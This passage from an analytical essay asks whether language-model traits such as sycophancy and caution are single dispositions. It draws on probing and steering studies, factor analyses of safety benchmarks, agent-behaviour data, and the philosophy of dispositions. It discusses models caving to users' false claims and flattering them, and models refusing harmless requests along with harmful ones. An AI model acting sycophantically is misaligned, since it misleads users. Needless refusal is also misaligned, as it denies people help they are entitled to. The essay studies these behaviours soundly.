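Researchers who study brain damage have long used this kind of evidence. Suppose a patient can no longer recognise faces but can still read. Recognising faces might be the harder task, so that mild damage to one general ability affects it first. A second patient who can recognise faces but can't read makes that explanation unlikely, because reading would then also have to be the harder task. The two patients form a double dissociation. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, propose double dissociation as a general test for whether two behaviours of a model are distinct.

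Steering can show that two behaviours are separate only if both have room to change, and in the arithmetic tests of Vennemeyer and colleagues they often didn't. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single dial controlled agreement, turning it up would therefore mainly make the model accept false claims, and turning it down would mainly make it reject true ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so a single dial could have produced the same results.

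Other tests make a single dial less likely. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other two, and steering still worked. They also tried questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. On these questions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2.

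Genuine agreement had much less room to fall, which makes that result look more selective than it is. Relative to their starting levels, sycophantic agreement fell by about 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%. Steering against genuine agreement removed about 16% of it and less than 1% of sycophantic agreement. The double dissociation therefore holds, but the effects are small. The separation of praise from agreement is more secure, because agreement with false claims started near zero and could easily have risen when the researchers increased praise.

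A double dissociation shows that each behaviour depends on something that the other doesn't need, or needs less. The two behaviours may still have something in common. A kitchen light and a doorbell can each fail alone, even though they run off one circuit. The behaviours may also have a single explanation. A broken ankle would stop Ryle's man from skating warily, and laryngitis would stop him from warning other people, but the same belief about thin ice explains both behaviours.

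Another limit of steering is that it shows which behaviors a researcher can separate, not which ones vary independently in ordinary use. Vennemeyer and colleagues added praise to true and false answers alike, so their data couldn't show whether a model that praises people more also tends to agree with them more.

### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of agreement. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's error and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise one kind from a model's activations, then tried it on the other. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

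| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, a probe or steering direction for one kind works nearly as well on the other. In Llama, probes lose much of their accuracy on the other kind. Steering Llama with the other kind's direction still changes its behaviour, but only about half as much as the matching one for facts and a third as much for opinions.

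Baez and colleagues warn that their sets of examples may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and a probe could pick up on those differences. But both models received prompts from the same collection, so the prompts alone are unlikely to explain why only one model kept the two kinds apart. Whether sycophancy is one thing may therefore depend on the model. It could be fairly unified in one company's model and fragmented in another's, even if users found the two equally sycophantic.

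The difference may matter for anyone trying to remove the trait. Using a single combined direction, Baez and colleagues lowered the rates in Llama to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions, the lowest they could reach without spoiling its answers. With separate directions, they reached 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, since two adjustable settings should do at least as well as one.

### Separable parts of one trait

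The obvious reply to the bundle view is that one part of a trait can change without the others. Gregariousness and assertiveness are both facets of extraversion, yet a shy person can learn to be assertive at work without enjoying parties more. To rebut this, a defender of the bundle view has to show that the parts of sycophancy are unconnected, which is much harder than showing that they are separable.

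In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found something like facets in how people see chatbots. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings formed three factors, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and the researchers conclude that one underlying construct connects them. However, the study that produced these correlations used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Instructions that raise agreement and flattery together will make the two correlate, even if they are unrelated in a model without such instructions.

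Training experiments give better evidence of a connection. Cheng and colleagues trained copies of Llama-8B to prefer less sycophantic answers, with a separate copy for each kind of sycophancy. On general advice, the original model avoided clear answers 73 points more often than people did. In the copy trained only against excessive validation, the gap fell to 36 points. Training only against vague advice also cut excess validation from 59 points to 6. Training against accepting assumptions had almost no effect, even on how often the model accepted them. Validation and vagueness therefore seem to change together. This may be partly because answers without validation also tend to be blunter, so training on them would discourage both behaviors.

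There is also evidence of shared mechanisms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, told Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A probe distinguished these modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a model that judged only the text was right 58% of the time. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the activations would reflect the different instructions. Without the instructions, the probe still identified the kind of social pressure in a situation 96.7% of the time, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the situations may explain this.

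More usefully, the researchers found that the main direction was nearly the same for all three modes, which differed in smaller components. The modes also used mostly the same attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other modes, and none was specific to either of the others. Two behaviours can therefore have distinct representations and still rely on mostly the same mechanisms, roughly as facets of one trait might.

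*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, suggests instead that sycophancy is a mixture of broader traits. For example, it describes strategic flattery as flexibility plus liveliness minus fairness, all of them facets in the HEXACO model. On this account, "sycophancy" covers several mixtures, but someone who knew a model's broader traits could predict which kinds of sycophancy it would show, so the mixtures aren't a random collection.

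So far the evidence for this proposal is slight. In four small models, the direction for sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion and hardly at all with emotionality, although several of the recipes include facets of emotionality. It also aligned noticeably with honesty-humility, even though people who flatter others to get what they want score low on that trait. The researchers suggest that modesty may explain this, but the sets of prompts may just have had a similar tone. A better test would be to add the directions for flexibility and liveliness to a model, subtract the one for fairness, and see whether the model starts to flatter people as the recipe predicts.

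## The view that narrow traits sit under a few broad factors

On the hierarchical view, the separable parts of a model's trait, or tracks, are real dispositions linked by a few broader factors, as broad human traits link their facets. Tracks under the same factor should then correlate strongly across models, and only weakly with tracks under other factors. If each model had a single character that varied from good to bad, one factor should account for nearly all the variation between models. If traits were bundles of unrelated habits, there should be almost as many factors as habits.

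### Eight safety tests and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. The benchmarks contain 5,255 prompts, or items. A program or another model scored each response 1 if the benchmark counts it as correct, such as a refusal to help with a crime, and 0 otherwise.

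A plain percentage would treat every item as equally informative. The researchers instead used item response theory, a method from human testing, which models the chance that model m passes item j:

P(model m passes item j) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability near that difficulty. On a benchmark of harmful requests, "ability" is mostly a readiness to refuse rather than a skill. If an item has a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above its difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less well. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating items had roughly ten times the discrimination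 of the least discriminating ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item, and allowed the factors to correlate. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Adding factors always explains more variance, so they also compared the results with random data of the same size. The third factor was larger than chance would produce, but the fourth wasn't.

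Models' skills look much more unified than this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' results on ten capability benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Safety took three factors to explain about as much, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and methods.

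The eight benchmarks fall under the three factors as follows:

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How responses get their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
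| Refusal strictness (opposite end) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering questions truthfully | Similarity measure |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Search for set phrases |

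Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but with truthfulness at only 0.01, so there is no general "safety" factor above all three. There would be one if models had a single character that varied from good to bad.

### Strictness without judgement

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. So a model that refuses more harmful requests usually also refuses more harmless ones. This could make it hard for a company to reduce a cautious model's needless refusals without also making it refuse fewer harmful requests.

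A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose a model rates the danger of every request and refuses anything above a threshold. In an invented example, harmful requests get ratings of 3 on average and harmless lookalikes get 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the model refuses 84% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 1, it refuses 98% and 50%. Differences in threshold alone would therefore produce a negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores, whereas models that differed mainly in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart would show a positive one, because better judgement improves both scores. The real correlation is strongly negative, at −0.7, which suggests that models differ more in strictness than in judgement. But this leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so some models may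 well do better on the two benchmarks combined than their strictness would suggest.

None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model flags a doubtful fact. TruthfulQA comes closest, since its questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods. If it is a fair substitute, knowing that a model is strict about dangerous requests hardly helps predict how careful it is with facts, and the word "cautious" covers at least two unrelated traits. The benchmarks also don't test the remaining track, which is asking before an irreversible action.

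Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the patterns they found, not necessarily validated constructs, and there are reasons to be careful with them. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but falls under "truthfulness", so either the name is wrong or some refusals have little to do with the others. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect how often a model uses a stock phrase when it refuses. Truthfulness also isn't independent of every strictness test, since ability on one of them, AHB, correlates with ability on TruthfulQA at −0.56.

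### How many factors there are

The finding of three factors depends partly on the method. A common variant of the comparison with random data, based on principal components, retains two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models to the individual items instead of the eight abilities. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, but predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four dimensions, by less each time. The researchers conclude that "at least two" is the robust result and that the third factor adds modest further structure.

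Studies of capability disagree even more. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

The link between the two kinds of refusal is the finding that matters most for caution, and it is the most secure because it doesn't depend on this choice. It appears even when the researchers allow only one dimension, on which HarmBench loads at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64.

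Correlations also don't settle whether language models differ by degree or fall into types. The statistician David Bartholomew showed in 1987 that a factor model implies the same correlations as a model with one more type than it has factors. Four types would therefore fit these data exactly as well as three factors. Someone who thinks training selects among whole characters could accept all the correlations and attribute them to four kinds of assistant.

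### Traits of models at work

Refusing requests is a small part of what models now do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* collected 345,667 public records of models working as agents, on tasks such as fixing software and browsing the web. The records cover 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. It analyzed a sample of 27,803 records.

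The researchers computed 318 features for each record. Of these, 211 describe the order and frequency of the model's acts, such as how often it plans after evaluating a result, and 107 describe its language, such as how often it writes "we". After removing the estimated effects of task and harness, they kept only the features that were stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks, and separated models from one another.

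This filtering is itself evidence about the unity of traits. The first requirement left 179 features, and the second left 118 of those. About a third of the habits that were stable within a task therefore did not carry over well to other tasks, which makes them look like the local traits that Doris ascribes to people. The last requirement left 79 features, and factor analysis reduced those to six factors:

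- **Planful:** the model states what it will do next at almost every step.
- **Deliberate:** it analyses what it has just observed before it acts.
- **Talkative:** it writes full sentences instead of terse notes.
- **Responsible:** it writes as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we", "you" and "please".
- **Energetic:** it narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections.
- **Absolutist:** it uses many negations and words like "always" and "never".

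To see whether the factors depended on any one task, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task each time. They used cosines to compare each factor's loadings with the originals. By convention, a cosine of 0.95 or more means two factors are the same. Planful and deliberate reappeared every time, with cosines of at least 0.97. Talkative, responsible and energetic averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. Absolutist was the least stable, with a cosine that fell to 0.61 without the software tasks and no match without the dialogue tasks.

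The evidence for the "planful" and "deliberate" factors is weaker than these figures suggest, because the features behind each one overlap. Those behind "planful" include the share of acts that are planning, the chance of planning after evaluating, and the chance of planning after reflecting. A model that plans often will score high on all of them, so a single habit of planning could produce the whole factor. The labels are also rough, because a language model assigned them and, on a sample of 56 steps, its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

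These results still support the claim that models have stable differences that extend across tasks. But they provide little evidence about caution, because none of the six factors concerns refusing or asking permission, and "responsible" describes only a collaborative way of writing. The researchers also analysed acts and language separately, so they could not have found a factor that covers both.

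### Whether the Big Five reappear

Language models' traits mostly don't fall under the human Big Five, even though models learn from human writing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews two earlier studies in which models' answers to Big Five questionnaires failed to group under the five factors. This might have happened because the questionnaires asked about human concerns, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

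Five factors emerged, but they were different ones: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with any Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons. The number five is again partly a choice, because comparison with random data suggested 19 factors. Contreras judged most of these to be products of the method and compared solutions with five to nine factors.

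Guardedness was nearly independent of the other four factors, which seems similar to the result for refusal strictness. But the guardedness factor comes from the models' self-descriptions. When 151 people rated samples of the models' actual responses, they agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but their ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at −0.14. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* reports a similar gap between self-description and behavior. Its energetic factor correlates with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and none of its factors has a reliable link to any of the Big Five.

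Human-like factors are easier to find when one model plays many people. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated the adjective study behind the HEXACO model with personas played by GPT-4. Their five factors were introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and one they called "provincial", with adjectives like "folksy" and "unscholarly". Introversion and dishonesty look like familiar human factors reversed. The factors seem to reflect what GPT-4 learned about how traits go together in people, which the Persona Selection Model depends on, but they don't describe how GPT-4 differs from other models.

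*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains why the failure to find the Big Five matters. A test can compare people and models only if it measures the same thing in both, which requires, among other things, that each question has the same loading in both groups. If the loadings differ, either the test is flawed or models' personalities, if they have any, work differently from people's.

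The hierarchical view does not require the Big Five, only some stable set of broad factors. A bigger problem is that the studies of safety, agents and questionnaires produced three lists of factors with little in common, partly because factor analysis can only organise what researchers choose to measure. Showing that models have one hierarchy would require measuring refusals, working habits and truthfulness in the same models and analysing them together.

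### Factors that belong to developers

All of these analyses except the one with GPT-4's personas compare different models, which are less independent of one another than unrelated people are. Alibaba's Qwen family supplies 36 of the 192 models in the safety study, and several others are Llama models that another company retrained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rates on two leaderboards were 42% and 60%, about double the rate expected by chance or more, and they were higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size.

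One company's priorities can even produce a factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found one large component that accounted for about half of the variance in capability scores. A smaller component, of borderline significance, seemed to reflect being good at working as an agent but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the analyst pointed out that the models scoring highest on it were all Claude models. Anthropic had apparently focused on agents that write code.

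Contreras tested for this problem by leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn. The factors usually barely changed, but the cosine for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models, and the cosine for guardedness fell to 0.81 without Anthropic's three. Contreras's published scores suggest why the verbosity factor is so fragile. One small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, scores 3.7 standard deviations below the average and alone accounts for 58% of the factor's variance.

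Industry-wide trends in training can have the same effect. In the study of agents, the responsible factor correlates with a model's release date at −0.68 and the energetic factor at −0.53. The researchers suggest that developers have increasingly rewarded terse, planned work over friendly conversation. If "please" and "we" became rarer in the same years for that reason, their frequencies would correlate across models even if nothing inside the models connected them.

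### From many models to one

Even if every developer worked independently and the factors found across models held up under every check, a single model could be organised quite differently from those factors, as a single person can. In *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, Lundh (2023) describes a study in which Molenaar and a colleague followed individual people who answered a Big Five questionnaire many times. Each individual's answers showed two, three or four factors, and the questions loaded on them differently from person to person. Lundh also describes research in which people who felt more fear tended to avoid more, but a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

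*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020) offers an explanation for such gaps. Differences between people result from long histories, whereas changes within a person over half a year reflect shorter processes. A model's history is its training, so a factor found across models may come from how developers train them. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests methods that allow for distinct groups of models, in case loadings differ between groups.

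Refusal strictness could be a single threshold inside each model, as described earlier, so that moving it would change both refusals of dangerous requests and needless refusals. But the two kinds of refusal could also correlate across models that learned them separately. Perhaps developers who worry a lot about harm include many training examples of refusing dangerous requests and also tolerate needless refusals, while more relaxed developers do neither. A developer could then train away the needless refusals without weakening the others. A factor analysis of 134 models would look the same in both cases.

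Defenders of the hierarchical view can fairly reply that the models in the safety study come from more than 30 developers, and it would be odd if so many companies had separately combined two unrelated habits in the same way. Some do borrow from one another, for example by training a model on the outputs of another company's model, but a trade-off this strong at least suggests that the usual training methods link the two kinds of refusal. In Contreras's study, at least 90% of the questionnaire items stayed on their original factor whichever developer was left out. The link is also useful to someone choosing between models, even if its cause is unknown. If strict models usually refuse harmless requests too, a hospital that buys a strict one should expect complaints.

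They can also deny that a factor has to be inside a model. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* discusses a dispute over this point in psychology. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom and two colleagues had earlier proposed that it could cause differences between people without playing a causal role in any one of them. A developer's policy on refusals would be roughly this kind of cause. It could explain why one company's models refuse more than another's, even though the policy is a human decision and not part of the network.

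This reply supports treating the factors as causes of differences between models, but no longer supports the claim that they are dispositions of each model. Researchers can test that claim by training copies of one model on different traits and looking for factors in the resulting changes, since the copies share the same developer and earlier training.

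## The view that unity lies in the behaviour and not in the weights

If a factor can explain differences between models without being part of any of them, perhaps a trait needn't be part of a model either. On the pattern view, a model's caution is one trait because its cautious responses form a pattern that people can understand and use to predict new cases, regardless of what produces the pattern. This is the closest of the four views to Ryle's own.

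### Explaining an act by a trait

Ryle thinks there are two ways to explain why a window breaks when a stone hits it. We can cite the stone's impact, which is an event and a cause, or the brittleness of the glass, which licenses us to expect such breakages but is not a further event. Ryle treats boasting from vanity in the same way. Alvarez, in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, points out that Ryle didn't deny that actions have causes, since something must set off the boast when it happens. He denied only that vanity is another thing inside the man that helps to produce it. On this account, "it asked before deleting the folder because it is cautious" fits the model's question into a familiar pattern, and can be true whatever the weights contain.

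Alvarez accepts part of this view. She doubts David Armstrong's claim that speaking of a disposition already implies an underlying property responsible for it, because philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has such a basis. But she thinks a trait is more than a regularity in behaviour. A mean person finds it easier to act meanly than not to, and a person who often feels the urge to run away but masters it isn't a coward. Alvarez therefore counts traits as causal conditions of action, though not as triggers.

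That seems right, and it means the pattern view needs more than a record of acts. The pattern has to include what a person or model would do under more pressure. Testers of the cautious model should find out how much arguing it takes to get it to delete the folder without asking.

### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's example of a bank balance, which is real but has no particular location, illustrates the view. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* adds that a person could be a financial genius and know nothing about how banks keep their records. Suppose one bank keeps a single record for each customer, and another keeps separate records for cheques, charges and cash machines. If both would honour the same payments, a customer could have the same balance at each. Dennett limits the comparison, because a bank must be able to state its commitments exactly, which nobody could do for vanity.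 He also thinks Ryle was too confident that mechanisms would explain little about the mind, because brains are much more complicated than banks.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to answer the suspicion that such patterns exist only in the eye of the observer. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, so that five black bars appear. Some of the dots are wrong at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and sending "five bars, with these exceptions" usually takes fewer. If nine dots are wrong, the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot. If a quarter are wrong, an efficient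 code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

We could list what the cautious model does in a thousand varied situations. If "it holds back when harm seems likely" correctly describes what it does in most of them, that sentence plus a list of the exceptions will be shorter than the full list, so the model's caution is a real pattern.

Dennett doesn't discuss when several tracks make up one trait, but his criterion suggests that they do when a single description of all the tracks is shorter than the separate descriptions combined. Being "glassy" fails this test because describing its two tracks together is no shorter than describing them separately. The pattern view can therefore meet Choi's demand for a way to tell one disposition from two.

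Dennett also produced nearly the same bars by a different process. He began with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random, giving all three the colour of the majority. This sharpened the clusters into bars, although no step was an instruction to print a bar. A careful observer can tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett argues that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bars. That depends on whether anything important happens at the edges.

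### Rival descriptions of one model

Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what Ella will do. They describe her beliefs and desires differently, and each treats some of her behaviour as noise. Both could make money in the long run and still disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one description the true one, so the choice between them is practical.

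Jones and Brown could disagree about the cautious model too. Jones says the model avoids doing harm, and treats its refusal to explain how to kill a frozen process as noise. Brown says the model refuses requests with alarming words, flags doubtful facts, and asks before irreversible actions. Brown's description is longer but has fewer exceptions. So caution is one trait for Jones and three for Brown, and on Dennett's account both may be describing real patterns.

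This is tolerable for a user who wants a rule of thumb, but less so for a company that wants to know how a model will respond when someone asks for a nerve agent in harmless-sounding words. Jones expects it to refuse, and Brown expects it to help. Testers can put that request to a model a thousand times, which nobody could do with Ella's decision, so ties between rival descriptions should be rarer for models than for people.

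### Matching a stereotype

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) gives a related account of attitudes such as believing, valuing and being grateful. He holds that to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match a stereotype well enough, where a stereotype is a cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. He models this on personality traits. To be extraverted is just to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in company and so on.

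Schwitzgebel calls this a superficial account, because it identifies an attitude with a pattern on the surface. A deep account identifies it with whatever causes the pattern. (Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the superficial account of belief.) He compares the two using a pair of imaginary cases:

- Aliens arrive who will give two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, and who plan and celebrate such trades. Nobody knows how their minds work, but it is natural to say that they value molybdenum more than gold.
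- A brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be surprised to hear the truth. It would be odd to say that she believes the sentence.

Behaviour seems to settle whether a model has a trait. If researchers found a strong internal direction for caution in a model that never declined a request, flagged a risk or asked a question, few people would call the model cautious.

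Matching a stereotype is a matter of degree. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, who feels grateful to an old patron in some moods and resents him in others. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and that once we have said when he has each feeling, there is no further fact about what he feels underneath. Similarly, the caution of a model that is careful about chemistry but careless with files would be only partly unified.

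A model can also lack the pattern altogether. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for a pattern of behaviour like a believer's, with no commitment about consciousness. One condition is that the pattern be fairly stable. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and arrived at cobalt. Newer models are steadier, but the example shows that, on the pattern view, producing suitable words once isn't enough for having a disposition.

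A single pattern can also have two sources. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, discusses Stephen Stich's suggestion that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one behind what a person says and the other behind what they do. If a belief had to be a single inner state behind both, such a person would have no beliefs, even when their words and actions agreed perfectly. Owens thinks we should drop that requirement rather than deny that the person has beliefs. Language models may well have separate states behind what they say and what they do, since their answers to questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly. When their answers and behaviour do agree, the pattern view still lets us attribute one trait to them.

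### Patterns across conversations

Some recent philosophical work on language models also looks for unity in behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a language agent, a program built around a language model, whose many conversations over a day gradually bring about a Valentine's Day party. Little would unify these conversations without the goal of holding the party, which connects them much as the vain man's aim connects his acts. An observer can recognise this goal without knowing how the agent works inside. But a party is a single project, whereas a cautious model handles thousands of unrelated requests, so its caution needs a looser sort of unity.

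In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to particular conversation threads, rather than to the model. These entities have "quasi-beliefs", meaning roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs. If he is right, a pattern found in one thread, such as caution, belongs first to that thread's entity. We would need to find the same pattern across many threads to ascribe it to the model.

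On the pattern view, the behaviours that express a trait needn't all come from the same weights. A company could use one model to answer questions and another to manage files. If the combined system declined, flagged and asked as a single cautious model would, it would have the same trait as that model.

### Two equally cautious models

Suppose two models behave identically in every possible conversation, and so match on all four tracks of caution. In the first model, one estimate of harm drives all four tracks, while in the second, each track has its own mechanism. Schwitzgebel holds that things with exactly the same pattern of dispositions have a personality trait to exactly the same degree, however different they are inside. On the pattern view, then, the two models are equally cautious, and their caution is equally unified.

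Schwitzgebel has a good argument for this sort of verdict. Suppose we said that Trina "believes" something, while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different inner architecture, only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and would use it far more often than "believes" or "schmelieves". Users of the two models would likewise want one word for what the models share, and "cautious" is the obvious choice.

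The verdict looks less satisfactory once someone trains the models. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that a model gives the cautious response on each track. In a toy version of the first model, one adjustable number w sets all four chances, so pᵢ = w. In the second, each track has its own number, so pᵢ = wᵢ. A third model combines a shared number with a separate one for each track, so pᵢ = w + uᵢ. In all three, every chance starts at 0.9. The company then trains each model on harmless requests until p₄, the chance of a needless refusal, falls to 0.1.

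| | Before training | After, one basis | After, partly shared | After, four bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other three tracks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The middle result comes from the usual training method, which changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error. In the partly shared model, w and u₄ have equal effects on the fourth track, so each falls by 0.4 to lower that track by 0.8. The fall in w also lowers the other tracks. A model whose tracks sustained one another, as in the network account of personality, could change in yet another way.

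The toy models are far simpler than real networks, but they still prove that complete knowledge of present behaviour is not enough to predict the effect of training. No conversation with them before training could reveal which column applies, so the company also needs to know about the basis.

### Counting reactions to training

A defender of the pattern view can reply that the two models never had quite the same dispositions. One was disposed to lose all its caution if someone trained away its needless refusals, and the other wasn't. If these dispositions count as part of the pattern, the models have different patterns.

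Ryle and Schwitzgebel both allow for this. Ryle's inference-tickets let their holders modify behaviour as well as predict it. Schwitzgebel describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women and responds to rejection by making excuses or quickly forgetting it. He thereby avoids the surprise that might eventually have corrected him, which helps keep the pattern in place.

However, this reply means that the two models no longer match, even though no user could ever tell them apart. The defender would have to say either that one is more cautious than the other, which seems wrong, or that they are equally cautious but their caution is unified to different degrees. The second answer is better, but it means that unity no longer depends only on the behaviour that leads people to call a model cautious.

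It is also strange to count reactions to training as part of a trait. People learn as they live, so how they respond to correction is part of their ordinary behaviour, whereas engineers fine-tune a model from outside. Alvarez notes that a disposition to be mean is not the same as being mean, and likewise a model that would become reckless after certain training is not reckless now.

Finally, the enlarged pattern makes the basis relevant again by Dennett's own standard. Suppose researchers trained copies of the first model in a hundred different ways and recorded how each track changed. The shortest description of the results would probably be that all four tracks depend on one shared part. The defender can still insist that "cautious" names the pattern and not the part, but anyone who wants to know the whole pattern will have to run those training experiments or look inside the network.

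## Whether one trait has one basis inside the network

Three of the four views make different predictions about a network's internals, and the fourth, the pattern view, is compatible with any of the results they predict. If a model has a single character, one feature of its weights should produce all four tracks of its caution, whereas if caution is a bundle of habits, each track should have its own basis. On the hierarchical view, taken as a claim about each model, the tracks should share part of their basis and differ in the rest.

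Most researchers have looked for a direction in the activations rather than a set of weights, because directions are much easier to find. When they report that a trait has a single direction, readers can take this to mean any of four things:

1. **Sufficiency:** adding one direction is enough to change the trait.
2. **Necessity:** erasing that direction removes the trait.
3. **One set of weights:** a single set of weights produces the trait.
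4. **Recurrence:** the trait has the same basis in different models.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a sleeping pill is sufficient to make someone sleepy but not necessary, since people fall asleep every night without one.

### How researchers find a direction

The best-known directions for traits are the persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *PERSONA* (2026) uses their method to find directions for the Big Five, in these steps:

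1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes forty questions that should bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.
3. The direction is the difference between the average activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't.
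4. They keep the direction from the layer where it works best, and use the other twenty questions to test it.

The subtraction produces a direction whether or not there is a trait to find. A researcher could contrast prompts that ask for a rhyme or mention a cat with prompts that do neither, and would get a direction for "rhymes or cats". So testing the direction matters more than the subtraction. One test is whether the activations for new answers lie further along the direction when the answers show the trait, as they should. But a direction could pass this test without causing the behaviour. Steering is the better test, because it shows whether changing the activations along the direction changes the behaviour.

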